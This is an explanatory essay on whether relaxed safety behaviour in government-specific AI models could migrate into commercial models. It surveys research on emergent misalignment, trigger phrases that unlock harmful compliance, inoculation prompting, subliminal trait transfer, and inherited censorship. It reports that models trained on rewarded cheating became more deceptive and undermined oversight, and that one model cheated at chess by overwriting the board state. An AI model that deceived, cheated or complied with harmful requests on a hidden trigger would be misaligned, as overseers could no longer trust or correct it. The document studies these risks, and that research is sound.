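Emergent misalignment also has limits:

- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found it broad but uneven from question to question.
- Wang and colleagues found it with human-written training data only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. After training on real coding tasks that rewarded cheating, a model became more deceptive and undermined oversight more, but did not become broadly misaligned.
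- Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code by training on about 200 harmless examples.
- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but most of it turned out to depend on a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned again and again.

### Tying a relaxation to a condition

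A developer could train a model to answer certain requests only when the system prompt indicates that it is running on a classified network, and to refuse them otherwise. Models can learn such conditions. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a particular phrase. After the training, it gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 63.3% of requests with the phrase and 4.2% without it, compared with 1.8% before.

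The difficulty is that the condition a model learns may not be the one the developer had in mind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, even though the question had nothing to do with recipes. They got similar results when they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations:

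| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | A fishing trip | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | Answer formatted as code | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | Answer formatted as code | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | Answer formatted as code | 25.0% |
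| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | Answer formatted as code | 43.3% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | A classroom request | 7.1% |

The classroom result makes the earlier control experiment less reassuring. Stating a legitimate purpose generally prevented misalignment in GPT-4.1, but some returned when a question resembled the training examples. This effect varies by model, and GPT-4o showed hardly any of it (0.3%).

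Developers can also use inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the bad behavior, the model learns less of a general tendency toward it. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used the technique when training its production models with reinforcement learning. A developer could similarly add the system prompt of a classified network to its permissive training examples.

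Inoculation works well on standard tests, but it doesn't eliminate the behavior. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) brought the behavior back with the system prompt "You write insecure code", and to some extent even with "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model did not.

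One of their experiments shows how unpredictable the leaks can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in the format of the training examples. They then repeated the training ten times with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the test left out the instruction, four of the ten models never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so at most 1% of the time. When the test included it, the models nearly always claimed to be Hitler. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often had the same effect. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. In models trained with a differently worded instruction, only close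 copies of it brought the persona back, so the wording a developer chooses can make a large difference.

Two later studies examined which prompts bring out the bad behavior. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a model an invented word for a quarantined environment and tied the bad behavior to that word. Every related prompt they tried increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the condition often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behavior when the model's internal activity is closer to its activity under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted leaks better than similarity in wording did, so a developer probably can't find all the risky prompts by reading them.

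By analogy, if a commercial model inherited a relaxation tied to a classified network, the relaxation might reappear for a customer whose system prompt resembles the government's. The customer might be a defense contractor, a company that sells software to police, or a publisher of spy games. This is conjecture, because all of these experiments tied bad behavior to a condition, rather than lawful but sensitive help.

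### How much of this applies to careful retraining

Dubiński and colleagues call their setup "small-scale and artificial", and the description fits most of this research. A developer retraining a model for an agency wants it to answer lawful requests competently, whereas these researchers trained models to produce bad code or poisonous recipes. The helpful-only and classroom results suggest that a generally malicious model is unlikely. A broader weakening of refusals is more plausible, because Qi and colleagues produced one without any harmful examples.

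A developer also has better ways to prevent that weakening than researchers did in 2023. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 examples of safe behavior into the Alpaca training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers fell only from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. The method in *RefusalGuard* limits how far training can disturb the internal patterns behind refusal. It preserved safety much better while keeping the model competitive at math. A developer that controls the whole of post-training can also repeat its full safety training after the specialized work, whereas Qi and colleagues could only submit examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

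Developers' own training methods may also leak less. In most of the inoculation experiments, models learned from answers written by other models. Training a model on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself, prompts related or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer caused any misalignment. The exact inoculation prompt still caused misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B. Including the written reasoning behind each answer also reduced leaks but did not eliminate them.

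Care in training only helps with the problems that a developer notices. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The model then looked almost perfectly well behaved on the standard questions, but its misalignment rate was about ten times higher when they asked for answers formatted as code. That rate was still only 0.41%, which a developer might reasonably accept, but the standard test did not show that the format of an answer mattered.

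## Spread through a shared base model

If relaxing a restriction in an agency's model also changes its behavior on unrelated topics, the change can spread to the commercial model only if the two share the training that caused it. How much training they share depends on the point in training where they diverge, which no developer has made public for a government variant. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Claude Gov's monitoring in some detail, but on this point it contains only the phrase "dedicated models for national security users".

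### What each fork point lets through

The company could make two copies of the base model after pretraining and give each its own post-training. Both copies would start with the same knowledge, but the company would train each separately on what to refuse. For looser refusals to reach the commercial model, the company would have to build them into the pretraining text, which shapes every model on that base.

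If the fork comes after general post-training, the government copy starts with the commercial model's refusals, and further training loosens some of them in that copy only. But the two models share much more training than they would with an earlier fork, so the company has more opportunities to accommodate an agency before the fork. Suppose the shared post-training makes the model refuse almost every question about explosives, and engineers have to undo this in the government copy for every release. They could avoid this work by training the shared model to refuse fewer of those questions. That would be migration, because the commercial model would have become more permissive for a government customer's sake, even though nobody copied anything from the government variant.

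Relaxed restrictions carry over directly only if the company builds the next commercial model on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the government variant. Engineers might do this if the checkpoint had become better at something commercial customers want, such as analyzing cybersecurity data. But a checkpoint fine-tuned on classified text would presumably have to stay on classified systems, and the ordinary commercial model is an easier starting point.

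### Weapons knowledge in the shared base

Spread through a shared base model is easiest to trace for dangerous knowledge, because developers have experimented with keeping it out of the base model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the remaining data. Filtering reduced the models' accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to random guessing and preserved their useful abilities.

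That 33% is a small change in absolute terms. A third-party summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing would score 25%, as on a test with four options per question, the models' lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. So even the unfiltered models did little better than chance. A filter might matter much more for a model that could help somebody build a weapon, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

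*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied the same idea to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on the paper with other institutions, explains the reasoning in a summary also titled *Deep Ignorance*. Refusal training and input filters try to suppress knowledge that remains in the model, which is plausible protection only when people can reach the model solely through interfaces that the developer monitors. If the material was never in the training data, an attacker has much less to recover.

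At least one large developer already filters its pretraining data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said in the documentation for its open-weight model that it had removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that OpenAI had hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o too. She also said that AI companies avoid disclosing how they pretrain, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risk. Outsiders would therefore have trouble noticing if a company stopped filtering.

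Suppose a defense laboratory needs a model with knowledge of nerve agents, perhaps to help detect them. A developer that filters its training data could supply one in a few ways.

The company could pretrain a second base model on the unfiltered text. The commercial model would still lack the filtered-out knowledge, but the company would pay for the most expensive stage of training twice for each new generation and have two families of models to test and maintain. Few companies would accept that for a single customer unless the contract were very large.

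The cheaper choice is to leave the knowledge in the shared base and guard it later with refusal training and classifiers. Much of the burden then falls on the public product. Ordinary users get blocked when a filter wrongly flags a harmless question as dangerous, and some dangerous questions get through. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said he didn't want to claim the safety systems around Claude Opus 4 were perfect, only that Anthropic had made them very hard to get past. He also acknowledged that a single malicious user who got through could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

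One possible compromise is to pretrain one filtered base model for everybody, then continue training the government copy on the removed text. The extra knowledge would stay in the government copy because it would be added after the models split. The developer may still be able to add this knowledge even though *Deep Ignorance* claims in its title that filtered models resist tampering, because the developer has all the removed text and far more computing power than most attackers. Whether the result would be as good as including the text from the start is an open question.

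If a company did drop its filter for a defense customer, the commercial model would contain more information but wouldn't immediately become more permissive. Every later decision about its safeguards would matter more, though, because relaxing a classifier is much riskier when the model behind it contains a lot of information about nerve agents than when it contains little.

Pretraining text can also shape a model's outlook without anyone intending it. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in Nature in which researchers found Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. To test the effect of such text, they further trained an old open model, Llama 2 13B, on 6,400 state-scripted news examples. The retrained model's answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original's nearly 80% of the time. With 64,000 examples, it described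 China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on commercial models, but they found that several GPT and Claude models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. By analogy, a company that added a large body of military doctrine to its general pretraining data might give all its models some of the military's assumptions about what is normal to ask. There is no evidence that any company has done this for a government customer.

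### Two ways to sell two levels of permissiveness

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are an example of guarding knowledge in shared weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version from June 2026, trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even a few percent of sessions is a lot of interruptions for a product with millions of users. Anthropic set the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and it accepts that they sometimes catch harmless requests.

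Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said it would deploy the model in collaboration with the U.S. government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that in September the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to certain U.S. organizations in Anthropic's trusted-access programs.

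The government also uses Mythos itself. The District Court noted that Anthropic had given government partners access to an earlier Mythos model in spring 2026, and cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it. Some agencies may therefore have a more permissive product than the public does, even without a separate government version of the weights.

OpenAI took the other approach with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant retrained for vetted users. The public model keeps its own trained refusals, so it depends less on filters. But OpenAI has to repeat the specialized training each time it updates the variant, and there is now a more permissive checkpoint that someone could build on.

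With a retrained variant, behavior tuned for the government would reach the commercial model only if an engineer started a training run from the wrong checkpoint, and the result could be hard to undo. With shared weights, someone would only have to change a setting in the public product. That is much easier to do, by mistake or on purpose, but the company could reverse it almost at once.

### How much retraining removes

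If a company did build a commercial model on a government checkpoint, the spread would depend mainly on how much of the relaxation survived the next round of training. Nobody has published a measurement of this. In the closest comparison, the original training adds refusals instead of removing them. Chinese developers train their models to comply with state censorship, and companies elsewhere then retrain those models for their own customers.

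The censorship is partly a legal requirement. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, explain that under China's 2024 safety requirements for public AI services, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is supposed to reject and no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a 2026 study of nine models and 145 politically sensitive questions, in which Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and Western models at most 3%.

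Some of this censorship may exist only in filters on a Chinese company's own service, in which case a foreign company that downloads the weights would not get it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) distinguishes these filters from censorship in the weights and concedes that its experiments can't fully separate the two. But it found that open-weight Chinese models were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country, which suggests that some of the censorship is in the weights.

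Ito and Takaguchi tested whether the behavior survives retraining. They took 300 questions about subversion of the state, damage to national security and separatism from a Chinese government-linked test set and posed them in Chinese to 25 models, including four that Japanese companies had built from Alibaba's Qwen. They then searched the answers for phrases that signal a refusal or a hedge, such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model". The Qwen average below is calculated from the individual results.

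| Models tested | Number | Average refused or hedged | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 9 | 54.2% | 29.7% to 67.0% |
| All Chinese models | 17 | 40.7% | 0% to 67.0% |
| Japanese models built from Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0% to 35.7% |
| Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0% to 21.3% |

Of the four Japanese models in the average, two never refused or hedged, one did so on 11% of the questions, and one on 35.7%. All four had gone through continued pretraining on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi couldn't tell why the results differed so much. They also withheld the models' names, so readers can't compare each model with the Qwen model it came from. The parent of the model with the 35.7% rate might have refused 67% of the questions or 30%.

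Counting phrases also misses some inherited behavior. One Japanese model answered a question about Taiwanese activism by calling Taiwan "an inseparable part of China". Another called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Neither answer is a refusal, but both sound like the Chinese government. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 refused none of the paper's politically sensitive questions, yet got the maximum score for steering its answers. A low refusal rate after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the original training no longer affects a model's answers. The evidence is somewhat better for the two Japanese models that scored zero, because Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and found much less of the political slant.

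Companies that try to remove the censorship do better, but the old behavior can come back. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers retrained DeepSeek's R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions. The retrained model refused fewer political questions and could still reason well. Perplexity, an AI search company, released a "decensored" version of R1 called R1-1776.

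*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of a 70-billion-weight R1-1776. The full-precision copy answered questions on all ten of the topic clusters that the compressed copy refused. This compression stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, and one would not expect it to revive censorship. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision version but was serving the compressed one to customers. A commercial model built on a government checkpoint could in principle have the opposite problem, passing its refusal tests and then losing some refusals when the company compressed it for sale. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test.

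Results conflict on whether censorship carries over to models that learn from a Chinese model only through its outputs, a process called distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, found no such transfer when it distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested the result on 152 pairs of prompts. But according to CTGT's post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, the company had distilled DeepSeek only into OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and a test with a Chinese base model was still to come. Its result therefore can't show what happens when the starting weights already carry the restriction.

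The comparison with a government relaxation is imperfect, because fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. This may explain some of the drop in refusals from Qwen to the Japanese models, but the same effect would not remove a relaxation and might even add to it. On the other hand, the Japanese companies weren't necessarily trying to change how their models refuse, whereas an American developer would deliberately train its next commercial model to refuse harmful requests. I expect that training to remove much of an inherited relaxation on the topics the developer tests, and less of it on other topics.

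### The Pentagon's worry about built-in values

The Pentagon has raised the opposite concern, that a company's values pass from its general training into the model the military buys. In a March 2026 memo, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called Claude a "black box" that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". In court, the government said it feared that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery to make it follow the company's "moral and policy judgments".

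Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". If Anthropic builds Claude Gov from a finished commercial model, the government model starts with the behavior the commercial model learned in training, even if Anthropic never uses the constitution in the later, specialized training.

On the accusation of secrecy, the District Court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had tried to interfere with the department's operations or planned to. The department tests each new Claude model with prompts that mimic real department work, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden change.

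A month later, a different federal court ruled for the Pentagon under a different statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that a supplier will "manipulate" a product. Two of the three judges thought that this didn't require bad intent and that training restrictions into Claude was enough. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

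The appeals court's reading makes restrictions in the weights a legal risk for a company that wants defense contracts. The company could fork earlier and give the military a model with separate post-training, leaving the commercial model unchanged. It could also train fewer restrictions into the shared model and rely on classifiers, which it can switch off for one customer. That would be cheaper, but it would make the model underlying the public product more permissive. No developer is yet known to have done either in response to the ruling.

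## Spread through reused training data

A company can carry some of the relaxation in its government variant into its next commercial model by reusing the data it made for the government, even if it keeps the variant on a separate branch and never builds on that branch again. Good training data is expensive, so a team that needs examples of frank answers about security will probably look first at what colleagues have already written.

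### What a company could reuse

A government project could produce several kinds of material that are useful in post-training:

- Example answers show the model how to respond, and the company fine-tunes the model to imitate them.
- Preference judgments record which of two answers a person, or another model, liked better.
- A reward model is a separate model that has learned from such judgments to score answers. In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes answers, and the scores determine which kinds of answer become more likely.
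- Test sets are fixed collections of questions that engineers use to compare versions of a model.
- Synthetic documents are articles, reports or dialogues that a model writes to serve as training text.
- User feedback includes ratings, complaints and reports of requests that the model shouldn't have refused.

A test set can influence a model even if none of its questions enter the training data, because engineers tend to keep the versions that score well on it.

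Suppose an intelligence agency complains that its model won't discuss how a militia might attack a power station. An engineer at the developer writes 3,000 similar requests without using classified information. The model drafts two answers to each, and reviewers pick the better one, usually the more direct. The developer fine-tunes the government variant on the preferred answers and saves those answers under a name like "security analysis, expert quality".

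Eight months later, another team wants its commercial model to stop refusing harmless questions from security consultants. The team finds the file, checks that the answers are accurate, and adds them to its training data. The model then answers some questions about power stations that it would otherwise have refused. The team may not know that the examples came from an intelligence contract.

This example is hypothetical, and there is no public record of a developer doing it. Reusing the data would count as spread only if the team would not have written similar examples itself.

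The reviewers' judgments could have a wider effect than the answers. A reward model trained on them would learn to favor directness, and the company could then use it to score answers on any subject. OpenAI has described a case, unrelated to governments, in which a reward intended for one setting changed the rest of a product.

### Goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the closest documented parallel. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and OpenAI trained the model with a reward that favored this style. OpenAI didn't realize that the reward gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures.

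OpenAI first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem very alarming, but a few months later there was a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where the words were appearing.

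The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

The system prompt's instruction to use playful language explained part of the difference. To find the rest, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

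OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model was also mentioning goblins more often without it. Staff tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. They concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's ordinary behavior.

Reused data could then reinforce the habit. OpenAI used answers that its models wrote during reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples. A model trained on goblin metaphors writes more of them, and those answers can become examples too. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

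OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that hid the habit without removing it from the weights. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant.

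OpenAI's evidence that the Nerdy reward started the habit is fairly good, though the company didn't publish an experiment that repeated the training without the reward. Its evidence that reused data spread the habit is weaker. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples contained the words, but the model's training began before OpenAI found the problem, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI doesn't report how much each contributed.

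Nerdy is also only loosely comparable to a government variant. Nerdy was a mode of one product, and OpenAI trained it into the same weights as every other mode. A government variant on a separate branch has its own weights, so a reward applied there can't directly change the commercial model. The reuse of one model's answers as training examples for a later model is more relevant, because it could also happen between separate branches.

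Developers also test refusals before each release and would probably notice a large drop, whereas nobody was watching for goblins. A small drop might be harder to notice than the goblins were, because staff could count an unusual word, but no single word shows that a model is slightly too willing to help.

### How traits pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could find the mentions of goblins in its training data, but in July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning.

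*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes the original experiment. The researchers gave one copy of a model, the "teacher", a system prompt saying that it loved owls. They asked it to continue sequences of numbers and removed any references to the trait from its answers. Then they fine-tuned a second copy, the "student", on the remaining numbers without the owl prompt. Afterward, students named owls as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers that the researchers had made broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment, even after numbers with negative associations were removed.

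The effect in these experiments depended on the teacher and student coming from the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher didn't give a Qwen student the preference.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights slightly. That shift affects the teacher's answers to many kinds of prompt, including prompts about numbers. If the student then takes one small training step toward the teacher's answers, its weights move in a direction that partly matches the teacher's shift, even if the prompts have nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights could learn the same numbers through a different change, one that doesn't affect its answers about owls.

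The theorem covers only a student that starts close to the teacher and takes a single step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee the same result over many steps. A shared starting point helps but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with pairs of small research models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, varying how much each pair had in common. They counted the students that became more likely to name the teacher's preferred animal than any control student. The control students' numbers came from a teacher without that preference.

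| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: different initial weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
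| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

If a company fine-tunes its government variant and its next commercial model from the same base model, the pair resembles the same-model rows. If it pretrains a new base for the commercial model, the pair resembles the other rows, where the typical effect was a few points or less. Companies that often pretrain new bases therefore have some protection against this spread, although the tested models are much smaller than commercial ones and the percentages may not be the same at that scale.

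### How robust the effect is

Some researchers think subliminal learning depends on a particular way of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from training all the weights in three larger models. Tang and colleagues did find an effect when they trained all the weights, but in a Pythia model with only 160 million weights.

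The result that applies to a commercial model depends on how its developer trains it. If the effect mostly requires LoRA, a developer that retrains all the weights faces much less risk from it.

The student may also show the trait only in conditions like those of its training. Nief and colleagues used the model's default system prompt when they trained a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in as many as 50.4% of its answers about animals. Without a system prompt, the same student mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A commercial product whose system prompt differs from the one used in training might therefore show little of a trait its model had acquired.

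Traits more complex than a favorite animal can also spread this way. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher model cheat in a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the state of the board, and then trained students on number sequences from that teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher, or from one altered at random, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

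The researchers also transferred a conditional behavior. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name, and its number sequences contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none of those with male names. A restriction relaxed only under a certain condition, such as a system prompt describing a classified network, might in principle pass to another model together with that condition. But the amount of transfer varied with the setup, and the student never matched the teacher.

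None of these experiments transferred a lower refusal rate. In most of them, the students trained almost entirely on the teacher's data, whereas a commercial training run combines data from many sources. So although subliminal transfer from a government variant is possible, visible examples in the training data seem a more likely cause of any change.

### Why filtering by keyword would fail

Filtering the government data for sensitive words would remove an example about attacking a power station, but it would not catch a loosened restriction that the government variant passed on through answers about cooking or spreadsheets. Those answers might contain no suspicious words, because the trait can lie in small preferences among harmless alternatives, such as which number comes next.

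Researchers disagree about what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that small changes, such as shuffling the numbers, destroy it. Tang and colleagues made a more drastic change, replacing each number with a random draw that preserved only how often the biased teacher chose each number first. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Rewriting or shuffling the data therefore does not reliably prevent the transfer.

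The signal can also travel through ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software updates. They removed animal words and used a second model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral one. The difference was 18.1 points when the paraphrased sentences insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and it wasn't statistically significant for owls.

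A student model can also pick up a bias without training on anything the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote the number sequences itself, and a second copy of the model, biased toward one animal, acted as judge. For each prompt, the researchers used the judge's probabilities to pick the sequences that best and worst fitted its bias, then trained the student to prefer the best fit over the worst. This shifted the student toward the judge's animal, though the effects were modest and uneven. Someone inspecting the training data would have seen only the student's own number sequences and which one in each pair was preferred.

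*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a teacher model selected preference pairs from an existing collection. The paper reports that training on these pairs passed on sycophancy or misalignment, even to different student models, although the pairs looked unrelated to the trait they were meant to convey. A company could do something similar by accident if it used a model or reward model from a government project to choose the best examples in a general dataset. The examples would not come from the government project, but the selection would still reflect the preferences the model learned there.

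On-policy distillation leaves even less to inspect, because the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues screened the student's text for words associated with the target animal, but the student still picked up the preference. They found that this method transferred the preference more consistently, and with less training, than training on numbers the teacher generated. Excluding animal names from the probabilities sharply reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it when the teacher and student came from the same model.

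A company has other ways to look for the responsible data. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to an animal preference. They found that removing the highest-ranked examples worked in some cases but not in others. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that prevents transfer without harming performance on the intended task.

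A simpler approach may be to record which model wrote, judged or selected each piece of data, and to test that model directly. Gisler and colleagues suggest that this may still work when filtering by content fails. A developer that knew its government variant had scored a dataset could leave the dataset out without needing to find anything wrong with it.

### Barriers around government data

The first obstacle to reuse is classification. A company generally can't copy text from a classified network onto the ordinary computers where it trains its public models. Claude Gov is only for people who work in classified environments, so a commercial team could probably use few of its conversations.

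Ramasamy, an Anthropic official, wrote in a court declaration that the company has no access to the prompts or other data that military users enter (*Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, 2026). Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, report that Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it has no access to Claude once the Defense Department has deployed it.

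Anthropic had a strong reason to emphasize its lack of access, because the government was claiming that the company could interfere with military operations. But a false declaration would have been risky, since the government helps run these networks and could have contradicted it. The District Court's findings also support Anthropic's account. Anthropic therefore probably doesn't collect military conversations from these systems for training.

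This conclusion may not apply to other developers. OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers on the department's classified networks. Biddle found a clause in the company's February 2026 contract update under which OpenAI engineers work inside the military, including at combat commands if the company sends them there, to help staff use the system. These engineers may learn a good deal about which requests the model refuses. They couldn't take classified conversations home, but they could remember that the model was too cautious about a certain kind of question.

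The main federal rule on reusing agency data is in the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It requires agency contracts to permanently prohibit companies from using non-public agency inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

For a civilian department this is a substantial barrier. For national security customers it has large gaps:

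- It doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies.
- It doesn't apply to AI that an agency acquires as part of a national security system, a legal category that includes classified systems and many military and intelligence systems.
- It covers contracts only if the agency invited bids at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, in other words from September 30 of that year. It also covers older contracts if an agency uses an option to renew or extend them after that date.

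The Pentagon signed its contracts with the four AI companies in July 2025, so the memo would apply to those contracts only if they are renewed or extended, and even then it would not cover AI in a national security system. It might apply to some routine office work on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, depending on how the department classifies that system and when it arranged each deal.

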